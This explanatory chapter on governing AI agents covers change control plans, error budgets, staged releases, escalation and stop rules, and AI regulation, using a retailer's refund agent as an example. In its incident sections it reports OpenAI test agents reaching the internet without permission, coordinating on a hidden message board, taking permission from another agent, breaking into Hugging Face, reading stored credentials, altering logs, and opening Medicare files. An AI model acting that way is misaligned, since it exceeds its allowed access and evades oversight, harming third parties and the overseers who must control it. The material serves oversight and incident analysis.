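A company can speed up approval by agreeing beforehand on which changes it will allow and what tests they must pass. The FDA has a formal version of this. The maker of a medical device must normally get a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety. With a predetermined change control plan, it can ask for permission for specified future changes when it first applies to sell the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should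 contain, and the FDA issued a newer version of the guidance in August 2025. The 2024 text recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. It states how often the maker expects to make them, whether every device gets them, and whether software installs them automatically.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and tell users about it. The maker sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers.
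- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

If a new version misses the pass mark, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test only if the failure proves unrelated to the plan, so it can't keep retesting until a version passes by luck.

The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original device and the version before it. Suppose the pass mark allows a loss of three percentage points of accuracy, and each of five updates loses two. Every update would pass a comparison with the previous version, but the fifth would be ten points worse than the original. If updates were compared only with the original, a device that had improved by ten points could lose the whole gain in one update and still pass.

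The guidance uses invented examples to show what falls outside a plan. In one, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms if the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies. If the retrained model can also predict emergencies before they start, the maker needs a new authorisation to advertise this, because the plan includes no test of predictions. In another example, software that examines skin lesions may be extended to phones whose cameras meet a stated minimum, but not to thermal cameras or to a version for patients. Even a listed change falls outside the plan if the maker departs from the protocol, for instance by using a different standard for what counts as a correct answer. Changes to the plan itself generally need a new review.

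Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs from CT scans, shows how a plan works in practice. Its maker's one planned change was to combine the scan with the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 44.6% of the patients who had the disease, compared with 41.0% for the old one, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, compared with 86.6%. To pass, the test required evidence that the new version was no more than ten percentage points worse on either measure.

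The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the published rates imply that the new one was right about eight of them. This was enough to pass but is weak evidence of an improvement. A ten-point margin is also wide for software that originally found only 41% of cases. The researchers, some of whom work for the maker, reused the patients from the study behind the original authorisation. This makes the comparison fairer, but developers who repeatedly reuse a test may start to fit their software to it.

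Few makers have adopted such plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024, which may explain part of the low figure. But RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes a research letter covering 2023 to 2025, which also found that most makers did not use them. A plan can include only changes the maker can foresee. These counts also don't show whether devices with plans are safer.

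The retailer could write a plan for changing the wording of its refund agent's emails and adopting new versions of the supplier's model. Each new version would have to handle the 3,000 stored cases with at most three errors, none of them a payment above the original price. The head of customer service and the risk manager would approve the plan once, and the engineers who use it could not alter it. The engineers should also never see 1,000 of the stored cases, or they may adjust the instructions until the agent passes those tests. A new tool, a higher cap or a new kind of customer would still need its own decision.

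### When failures use up the budget

Some faults will get through these tests, so the retailer also needs an error budget, an agreed limit on failures that triggers a restriction. The idea comes from site reliability engineering, Google's approach to keeping large online services running.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) uses an invented game service that aims to handle 99.9% of requests successfully. Its error budget is the remaining 0.1%, or 1,000 errors in a million requests over four weeks. If the service exceeds this budget, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires an investigation and at least one top-priority repair. The chief technology officer settles disputes. Thurgood reports that changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so a halt removes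 the most common cause while the team works on repairs.

Suppose the retailer allows ten wrong refunds a month, which is also 0.1%, and finds the tenth on the 15th. An agent that averaged ten errors a month would have made about five by then, with only a 3% chance of ten or more. Something has probably got worse, unless the ten errors have a shared cause, such as a single faulty product.

If one of its own changes probably caused the fault, the retailer should stop releasing new features until the team has repaired it. If the supplier has changed the model, stopping features won't remove the cause, so the agent should drop a tier and an employee should approve its refunds. If nobody knows the cause, the retailer should do both. Google Cloud describes a more gradual policy, in which engineers first get an alert, then ask the developers for help, and block releases only when the 30-day budget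 is gone and nobody has found the cause.

The retailer should count errors over the previous 30 days instead of by calendar month. With a calendar count, the restriction would end on the 1st, and the agent could make ten more errors before being restricted again. Google Cloud (2018) also recommends a rolling period, and warns that if developers keep building features during a freeze, unreleased changes pile up and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable afterwards. Developers should therefore work on repairs during the freeze, and release any backlog a few changes at a time.

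Counting errors is harder for the retailer than for a game service, where software can usually record a failed request. If ten of 10,000 refunds are wrong, a monthly sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including any of them. The nightly comparison covers every refund but finds only overpayments. An unspent budget could mean that the agent makes few errors or that nobody finds them. The finance manager should keep the count, because the team that wants to release features has an incentive not to look for errors. Thurgood's policy addresses part of this problem by requiring repairs when misclassified errors would have meant missing the target.

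An error budget also assumes that some failures are tolerable. The retailer can tolerate ten wrong €40 refunds a month, but it shouldn't set an error budget for deleting customers' payment records.

### Starting with a small share of customers

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of cases and widens it only if the results hold. Suppose the retailer tries a new version of the agent on 5% of its refunds for a week:

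10,000 × 0.05 × 7/30 ≈ 117 cases

If a defect affects a share p of cases independently, the chance of seeing it at least once in n cases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A defect that affects 2% of cases has a 1 − 0.98¹¹⁷, or about 91%, chance of appearing at least once in 117 independent cases. The chance falls to about 11% for a defect that affects 0.1% of cases.

| Share of refunds | Cases in a week | Chance of seeing a 2% defect in a week | Chance of seeing a 0.1% defect in a week | Time for a 95% chance of seeing a 0.1% defect |
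|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 117 | 91% | 11% | Six months |
| 25% | 583 | Over 99.9% | 44% | Five weeks |
| 100% | 2,333 | Over 99.9% | 90% | Nine days |

The small stage limits the damage from common defects. At 5%, the 2% defect would affect two or three customers in the week, compared with 47 if everyone had the new version. The 0.1% defect would affect only two or three customers a week even after a full release, so missing it at first would cost the retailer about €90 a week. For a rare error that costs thousands each time, the retailer has to rely on its hard limits, because no stage of reasonable length is likely to reveal it.

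These percentages assume that someone checks every case properly, which takes about six hours for 117 refunds. If the checkers miss half the errors, the chance of noticing the 2% defect falls from 91% to 69%. The retailer also has to choose the customers at random, since a trial on the simplest claims would make the new version look better than it is. Even a random sample would include no Christmas returns if the trial ran for only a week in February.

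A single error doesn't prove that the new version is worse. If the old version got 1% of refunds wrong, it would also make about one error in 117 cases. The retailer can run the old version on the same 117 messages without letting it pay refunds, then examine the cases where the two versions' decisions differ, as the Fibresolve researchers could with their ten patients.

It can also reverse the arrangement before the first stage, so that the old version pays while the new one only drafts its decisions. This exposes no customer to the new version, but it doesn't test the payment tool or how customers respond. The FDA is considering similar trials in which a medical device runs without affecting anyone's care. None of this is possible if a supplier replaces its model for every customer overnight, which is another reason to ask for the right to keep the old model.

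### What is left for a change-approval board

Before these methods were common, many companies sent changes to an outside board for approval. In a 2019 survey, DORA found that such approval was associated with slower delivery and no fewer failed changes. The researchers relied on people who work in software to describe their own organisation's approvals and results, so they could not observe the changes or test what would happen if a company abolished its board.

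The finding also predates coding agents. Britain's financial regulator has since counted actual changes, but it did not compare similar firms with and without boards. In 2026, Amazon reportedly introduced a two-reviewer rule for critical systems. This is compatible with DORA's advice because the rule required more review by engineers rather than approval by a board.

A board has too little time to judge each change, but it may still be good at approving plans. It could spend an hour deciding which changes the refund agent's plan allows and what the pass mark should be, and then see only changes that fall outside the plan.

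### A ceiling on open safety debt

An agent can pass all its tests and stay within its error budget while the list of known gaps around it grows. The retailer can limit that growth by setting a ceiling on open safety debt and refusing to release new features that would push the debt above it.

Suppose the ceiling for the refund agent is €100,000 of monthly exposure. The debt card for refunds to other bank accounts lists €60,000. A gap counts in full until someone has tested the constraint on it, and nobody has tested whether phoning customers would stop a thief. A card for damage refunds without photographs adds €32,000. The head of customer service wants the agent to give goodwill vouchers, which could lose €20,000 a month. That would bring the total to €112,000, so she has to wait. If an engineer first makes photographs compulsory and shows that the rule works, the total including vouchers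 falls to €80,000 and they can go ahead.

The sum is rough because it counts a refund twice if two gaps affect it, and it leaves out any card whose exposure is unknown. The retailer therefore needs two more conditions: no card may be past its review date, and the finance director must approve any release while a card on that agent has an unknown exposure.

Teams under pressure to release could get round the ceiling in several ways:

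- They can leave a gap off the register.
- They can lower the estimate, for example by deciding that only a tenth of the account changes could realistically be fraud.
- They can weaken the safety claim. If "accounts that belong to the customer" becomes "accounts that the customer names", the gap disappears on paper.
- They can describe a new feature as a repair, because repairs have to remain possible when the ceiling blocks other changes.
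- They can close a card after a quick fix that nobody has tried to break.

The risk manager should therefore set the exposure figures and approve any change to a safety claim, and the outside auditor should retest a few closed cards each quarter. Unreported gaps are the hardest to deal with, because reporting a gap moves a team closer to the ceiling and so gives it a reason to stay quiet. The retailer could wait 30 days before counting a gap that a team reports itself, unless the gap is already causing harm. A gap that somebody else finds would count at once. This idea is untested, and a team could exploit the 30 days by reporting a gap just before a release. AI laboratories face similar temptations when a release depends on a safety case, with much more at stake.

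### Three changes to the refund agent

The retailer can now set a release path for each size of change. The times below are estimates. The business customers would bring roughly 300 refunds a month.

| | Small: new wording in refund emails | Medium: a new version of the supplier's model | Large: refunds to business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the plan | Yes | Yes, if it meets the pass mark | No |
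| Tests before release | Replay of the 3,000 stored cases (one hour) | The same replay, then three days of drafting decisions without paying | New cases with invoices and contracts, and attempts to deceive the agent (four weeks) |
| Who decides | A second engineer | A second engineer, with a possible veto from the head of customer service | The managing director allows the use, the head of customer service sets permissions, and the finance director accepts any gap within his limit |
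| Stages | Everyone at once | 5% for a week, 25% for a week, then everyone | Employees approve every refund for two months; the agent then pays up to €200 alone for a quarter of these customers for a month, then for all |
| Total time | Half a day | Just under three weeks | About four months |

The platform assigns the path, so the author of a change can't label it minor. For example, the platform treats new email wording as a medium change if it alters more refund decisions in the replay than rerunning the old version does.

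The medium path takes more staff time than you might expect from its three-week schedule. If the two versions disagree on 2% of the stored cases, staff will spend three hours checking those 60 cases and another 35 hours checking all 700 refunds in the first two stages. Checking those 700 refunds has only about a 50% chance of revealing a defect that affects one refund in 1,000, so the nightly comparison and the error budget have to catch the defects that staff miss.

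On the large path, two months produce about 600 approved refunds. If employees find no errors, the head of customer service can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, or fewer than two wrong refunds a month on average. She may still prefer to wait if business refunds are much larger. The ceiling on safety debt also applies, so an unrelated open gap can delay the launch.

If any of these releases goes wrong on a Saturday night, the engineer on call can stop the agent without anyone else's approval. The platform lead can restart it on the old version once she knows what happened. A new fix can skip the waiting periods but not the replay, which takes only an hour. If the supplier has retired the model the old version used, the retailer can only keep the agent stopped and have employees issue the refunds by hand.

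## How should problems be escalated, and who can stop an agent?

The retailer's engineer on call may stop the refund agent at any hour, but somebody or something has to alert her first. Escalation means passing a decision or problem to someone with more authority or knowledge. The trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 and OpenAI in 2026 both had warnings before the worst damage but kept the systems running.

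### What an escalation path contains

An escalation path needs a trigger, a recipient, information to send, a time limit and a rule for what happens if nobody answers. For double refunds, the trigger could be a second refund on the same order. The alert should go to one person's phone, because each reader of a shared mailbox can assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. It should say how many orders have been refunded twice, how much money has been paid out and how to stop the agent. "22 orders refunded twice since 18:40, €880 so far" is more useful than an error code.

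If the first person alerted doesn't reply within the time limit, the alarm can go to a second person and then a third. If nobody on the list replies, the platform should stop the agent automatically.

### Whether a stop can come in time

Wallich and Douglas, who proposed the debt register, also give a test for whether an organisation can contain a harm:

time the harm takes to occur > time to detect it + time to respond

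For a loss that builds up gradually, the left side is the time until the loss exceeds what the retailer can bear. If every refund went wrong, the retailer would lose about €556 an hour. The nightly comparison of payments with prices can take 24 hours to find the fault. If stopping the agent took two more hours, the retailer would lose about €14,400 in total. If software compared payments with prices every 15 minutes and the engineer stopped the agent within another 15, the loss would be about €280.

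Suppose the retailer can bear a loss of €5,000 from one fault.

| Fault | Loss per hour | Time until the loss reaches €5,000 | Stop after 26 hours | Stop after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refund in ten is wrong | €56 | 90 hours | In time | In time |
| Every refund is wrong | €556 | 9 hours | Too late | In time |
| Every refund is 100 times too large | €55,600 | 5 minutes | Too late | Too late |
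| The coding agent deletes the wrong customer table | €200,000 at once | None | Too late | Too late |

A faster escalation path would save the retailer when every refund is wrong but of the usual size. No engineer can respond quickly enough to contain the oversized refunds or the deletion, so those need automatic limits or prior approval. The test also works only if somebody eventually detects the fault, which the nightly comparison can't guarantee.

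### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, obsolete code in its order system bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for. The sequence below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case and neither admitted nor denied most of the findings (SEC, 2013).

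| When (New York time) | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | Nobody | A technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last. Knight did not require a second person to check. |
| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 | Potentially a group of employees, who received 97 automatic e-mails naming the error | Nobody acted. Staff generally did not read these messages, which Knight had not designed as alerts. |
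| 9:30, when the market opened | Senior staff, who saw large holdings building up in one account | They could not quickly tell where the holdings came from. Their screen did not show the account's $2 million limit. |
| The next 45 minutes | The technology team | They looked for the cause while the system kept trading. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to them. |
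| About 10:15 | | The orders stopped. Knight eventually lost over $460 million. |

Knight had 89 minutes before the market opened when it could have caught the fault without harm. The e-mails were triggered automatically and even named the error, but nobody was assigned to read them, and nothing happened when nobody replied. However, the important messages are easy to pick out in hindsight, and the group may have received many others that didn't matter.

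After 9:30, the problem was detected quickly, but Knight was slow to respond. It lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading, so it needed to stop the system before diagnosing the fault. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, they tried to repair the system while it was running, and going back to the old code made the problem worse. A stop should therefore disconnect the system from anything it can harm and leave the repair for later.

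### The Hugging Face incident, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test. OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe who knew what beforehand.

| When | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The July incident leaders did not know about the board |
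| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents in a test who were using such a board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and began repairs |
| 7 July | The incident leaders still did not know about the message board | OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC |
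| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI had not detected what its agents were doing | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were safe |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Responders connected the alarm with the breach | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test, then informed the public the next day |

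After regaining internet access on 8 July, the agents took just over three days to extract the first secrets from Hugging Face's systems. A stop within those three days would have passed the containment test, but OpenAI's next alarm came after eleven and a half days. The response took another five and a half hours, during which agents read 956 stored passwords and keys belonging to OpenAI.

The decision on 27 June is more instructive than the late alarm, because the monitoring had worked and people had found the right explanation. They then advised that a stop was "not required", which put the burden of proof on whoever wanted one, as NASA's managers did before the Challenger launch. OpenAI has since reversed that burden for its most severe alerts. It expects the staff it alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building software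 to end a test if nobody responds.

If that rule had covered the alarm on 19 July, the pause would have come by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored passwords. The rule might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the staff understood that alarm, and people who can explain an alarm may treat it as settled even though the behaviour behind it is real. The rule would be safer if it specified that only a finding that the alarm was false counts as an answer, and that "it's one of our own tests" doesn't.

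OpenAI also claims that its current monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how they would perform in the next one. And an alarm had already reached people two weeks before the breach.

Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI's own account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed warnings and failed to act on them, but its source was OpenAI's technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, had better access for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. But they studied how the agents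 behaved, and according to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the investigation covered 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI defined and one that began after the warnings in May and June.

OpenAI's own wording also varies. In its technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the shorter account published the same day, it says they "should have".

### The Medicare files

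On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI discovered this in August, at least six weeks later, and reported it on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event.

Stopping the agent could not have contained this harm, because the harm was complete once the agent had opened the files. Only limiting what the agent could access would have prevented it. Earlier discovery would still have helped, because the people responsible for the files could have checked sooner what the agent had seen. It is unclear from the dates whether anyone at OpenAI noticed a sign of the problem in June. If someone did, the company had a problem with escalation. If no one did, it had a problem with monitoring.

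An escalation path needs a deadline for telling outsiders as well as colleagues. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, whereas the report of the Medicare access came between 10 and 40 days after its discovery. OpenAI says its new incident procedure will settle who decides on notifying the people affected.

### Alarms from agents, monitors and people

An agent can escalate a problem itself. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the agent always pauses at a fixed step, from escalation, where it pauses because it judges that it shouldn't continue alone. The refund agent might escalate when a customer's message contradicts the order record. The retailer's staff then need to step in only on difficult cases, but Safin and Balta warn that an agent loses people's trust if it asks for help too often or too vaguely.

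A worse weakness is that escalation depends on the agent recognising the problem. An agent that confidently misreads the refund policy will never ask for help. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

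An agent that stops to ask for permission may accept it from another agent. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent paused after reasoning that its plan was unauthorised. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board, and the first took this as permission and carried on. Other agents refused to take part and wrote in their reasoning that the activity was wrong, but OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on these tests. The retailer should let only a named employee answer an agent's request, through a channel that other agents can't write to.

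A monitor doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, and it works at night. However, it can only detect problems that someone has set it up to look for, and it may fail when the company most needs it. Knight's monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy, so its reports were inaccurate on the morning of the losses. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their own logs, which could hide their actions from a monitor that reads those logs.

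False alarms are the other difficulty. A check every 15 minutes runs 2,880 times a month. If one check in 100 raises a false alarm, the engineer gets a call almost every day and will probably start to ignore the calls. If one in 1,000 does, she gets about three a month.

People notice things that nobody thought to write a rule for. A service employee, for example, may hear a customer mention a second payment. But she sees only a few cases, may worry about looking foolish, and may not know whom to tell. The OpenAI team that saw the message board in May had the most useful information anyone had for weeks, but it didn't reach the people leading the response in July.

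The retailer should use all three, with a different path for each.

| Part of the path | The agent is unsure | A monitor finds a pattern | An employee notices something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The message and the order record disagree | Two refunds on one order, or 40 refunds in an hour | Anything that looks like serious harm |
| Recipient | Service employee on duty | Engineer on call, by phone | Engineer on call, by phone |
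| Information sent | The order, the rule in doubt and the action the agent proposes | Number of orders, money paid so far and how to stop the agent | What she saw and when, with no need to explain it |
| Time limit | One working day | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| If nobody answers | The payment stays on hold and the case goes to the head of customer service | The platform stops the agent | The employee stops the agent herself |

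An alarm from an employee should also go into a record that everyone can search. If a second person reports something similar three weeks later, the engineer can connect the two.

### Why many people should be able to stop an agent

Suppose a service employee hears about a double refund at 18:00, and the head of customer service returns at 8:00. If the agent is paying every refund twice, waiting 14 hours would cost the retailer about €7,800. Stopping the agent overnight would delay about 190 refunds, and processing them by hand would take employees nearly ten hours and cost perhaps €290 in wages. On money alone, the employee should stop the agent if she thinks there is more than about a 4% chance that it is paying every refund twice.

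The threshold depends on how bad the fault is. If the fault affected only one refund in ten, the expected saving would fall to €780 and she would need to be about 37% sure. She can't calculate this at 18:00, so the retailer has to give her a simple rule in advance, such as stopping the agent after any confirmed double refund.

Letting more people stop an agent also makes it more likely that someone who notices a fault can act on it. If 20 employees each have an independent 10% chance of noticing a fault within an hour, the chance that at least one does is 88%, compared with 19% for two employees. If only two managers could stop the agent, anyone else who noticed the fault would have to find one of them first.

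Letting more people stop the agent will also lead to more needless stops. If each of the 20 employees stops it needlessly once in two years, the retailer has ten false stops a year. At €290 each, they cost €2,900, less than one justified stop would save on a bad night. This figure leaves out the delay to customers and the annoyance of managers, who may begin to demand reasons before anyone presses the button. That would make the next employee hesitate. The head of customer service can review each false stop to improve the trigger, without asking the employee to defend herself.

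She can also make false stops less disruptive. Tallam lists six interventions besides allowing or refusing an action: pausing it, escalating it, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the action, deferring it or rolling it back. An employee at the retailer could suspend payments while the agent went on reading messages and drafting refunds. If the alarm proved false, the drafted refunds would be ready to pay. A full stop would still be available when she doesn't know what is wrong.

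This argument fails where stopping is dangerous. If an agent controlled a hospital's ventilation, switching it off could do more harm than the fault, and a prankster with access to the stop button could cause an emergency. The system needs a safe fallback, such as fixed settings that staff can maintain by hand, before a company can let everyone stop it.

### Why few people should restart it

When an agent is harming customers, each extra approval required to stop it prolongs the harm. Requiring an extra approval to restart it mostly adds delay, whereas a mistaken restart exposes customers to the same fault again while people believe they have fixed it.

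Before OpenAI's restart on 7 July, for example, the security team had blocked the weakness it had found and had reasonable grounds to think the problem was over. But it didn't have the earlier observations about the message board, which would have suggested that the agents could look for another route together. Within a day of the restart, the agents were communicating and using the internet again.

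Before the retailer's platform lead approves a restart, she should therefore know whether the team can reproduce the fault on the test copy and whether the repair removes it. She should also know whether anyone in another department has seen anything odd in the past month, and whether returning to an older version could revive an old fault, as it did at Knight. If nobody can find the cause, she can still restart the agent on a lower tier.

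She also has to know that everything has stopped. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the breach, then found another version still running on 29 July. It is now developing tools to halt tests by type across the company. The retailer has only two agents, but the refund agent may have scheduled jobs or a second copy on a test server with live passwords. A short quarterly drill at a quiet hour would show whether payments stop and how long that takes.

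### Refunds that wait

While the agent is stopped, about 333 customers a day go without an answer. The retailer should tell them straight away when a person will look at their case, or many will write again and add to the queue. If employees can't process every refund by hand, they can start with the customers who have waited longest or who say they need the money.

Stopping the agent will leave some refunds half finished. It may have paid a customer without sending the email, or promised a refund that it never paid. Before anyone processes these cases, software should check them against the payment records so that no customer is refunded twice. A coding agent needs a different rule, because halting it partway through a change could leave a database unusable. The stop control should undo the unfinished change if possible. If it can't, it should call the engineer before halting the agent,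 unless the change itself is causing the harm.

The agent shouldn't clear the backlog all at once when it resumes. Paying 333 waiting refunds in a few minutes would trip the circuit breaker, and someone might then be tempted to raise its limit. If the platform allows 50 refunds an hour while 14 new ones arrive, the agent needs about nine hours to catch up. An employee can check the first 50 before the rest go out, which takes two and a half hours. Any approvals from before the stop should lapse, because the fault may have affected the information employees relied on when they gave them.

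## What do regulators and standards require?

The retailer chose its own controls, from named owners to the rule that any employee may stop an agent. In December 2026, the law would specifically require hardly any of these controls from a company that sells kettles. The most direct advice on agents is voluntary. Binding rules on who must oversee AI apply to financial firms in Britain and, from December 2027, to certain uses of AI in the European Union.

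### Singapore's advice on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that buy them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists the latest version as an adopted "design requirement", a label that makes the framework sound more binding than it is.

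The framework has four dimensions:

- The organisation assesses and limits the risks beforehand, by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the tools and data an agent can reach.
- It makes people meaningfully accountable, by dividing responsibilities and setting checkpoints where a person must approve an action.
- It adds technical controls, such as tests before release and monitoring afterwards.
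- It helps the people who use an agent to do so responsibly, by training them and telling them what the agent can do.

The framework suggests checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as deleting data or making payments, and unusual behaviour. Users can add their own, such as a limit on purchases. Because this is guidance, the retailer can exempt small refunds, although the payments example, taken literally, would require approval for every refund. The retailer's permission table already follows the suggestion about unusual behaviour.

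The framework also advises organisations to audit whether human oversight still works despite approval fatigue and automation bias. This advice goes further than the binding rules in Europe and Britain.

IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026. The new version has more than ten case studies of real deployments, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists new advice on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias. The case studies address the common complaint that nobody knows how to apply such frameworks. Showing that the advice prevents harm would require comparing error rates before and after companies adopted it.

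### The EU regulates by use

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used to help hire or evaluate workers, judge creditworthiness or mark exams, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its purpose and much less on its autonomy.

The retailer's refund agent pays out €400,000 a month, mostly without review, but is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the head of customer service bought an AI tool that scored her employees by how many planted errors they caught, that tool would be high-risk even if it only produced a report for her to read. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it treats a risk to an employee's career as more serious than a risk to the retailer's money. This makes it a poor guide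 to which agents a company should worry about.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system safely with a button or something similar. The article requires prior human confirmation in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

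A stop button satisfies one part of Article 14, but nobody could press it in time to contain the retailer's oversized refunds. Article 14 also requires measures that match a system's risks and autonomy, so a provider could hardly rely on the button alone for a fast-acting agent.

Article 26 applies to the deployer. For the tool that scores employees, the retailer would have to:

- use the tool according to the provider's instructions;
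- assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor how it works, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it seems to pose a serious risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell the affected employees and their representatives before using it.

Large companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

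The duties for most high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Omnibus came into force. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

An agent can also become high-risk after a company has bought it. If one of the retailer's managers connected a general-purpose agent to staff records and asked it to rank people for redundancy, that new purpose would be high-risk. Under Article 25, the retailer could then count as the provider and take on the provider's much heavier duties, including those under Article 14. The authority drift behind the retailer's courier claims can therefore also change its legal duties, which is another reason to block connections that an agent's owner hasn't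 approved.

### Britain makes a senior manager answer for it

Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, has no separate rulebook for AI. Its main tool for assigning responsibility is the Senior Managers Regime, which grew out of a parliamentary commission that criticised bankers for using group decisions to avoid personal responsibility. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

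Regulators have already used the regime after a technology failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many could not use their accounts. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised the supplier responsible for the platform. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard infers from past cases about IT systems that senior managers must consider a new AI tool's purpose, dependencies, testing, approval and performance in practice. A manager who ignored this inference would be taking a considerable risk.

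It is less clear what counts as a reasonable step when an agent makes thousands of decisions a day. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a non-binding review commissioned by the FCA's board, Mills (2026) agrees that the regime still applies, but says firms and regulators have yet to work out how it operates as systems become more autonomous. No firm that took part argued for changing the regime.

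Mills adapts the scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang into a spectrum of five roles, and the retailer could have examples of them all.

| The person's role | What the AI does | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a defined task on request | An employee asks for a summary of the refund policy |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | An employee and the agent work out a reply to a difficult complaint |
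| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for guidance | The agent prepares a plan for a product recall and asks which customers should come first |
| Approver | Prepares or starts an action that the person authorises | The agent proposes a refund of €320 |
| Observer | Acts within set limits while the person monitors the results | The agent pays a €40 refund |

The refund agent appears in the last two rows, so the spectrum works better for classifying actions than whole agents. Mills expects firms to automate routine actions that are easy to reverse and to put stronger controls on high-value ones. The review also warns against treating human oversight as a simple safeguard. When the human is an observer, it is hard to establish who consented to an action, who is accountable and how a customer can get redress.

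The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement, on 19 October 2026 and last changed it on 1 December. As the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the collection contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements. It covers AI that a firm builds, buys, receives inside another product or gives to staff to support their decisions.

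Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says a firm should be able to explain who oversees its models from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to take responsibility for the risks of AI in their areas from the design stage. They must understand enough to challenge technical experts, but needn't be experts themselves. Compliance, risk and audit staff should have the expertise to question a deployment and the authority to intervene. Firms should also consider negotiating for notice of model changes, which the retailer wanted from its own supplier.

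The FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their agents, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). An inventory is useful because firms can lose track of their systems, as OpenAI did when it overlooked a running model during its shutdown in July.

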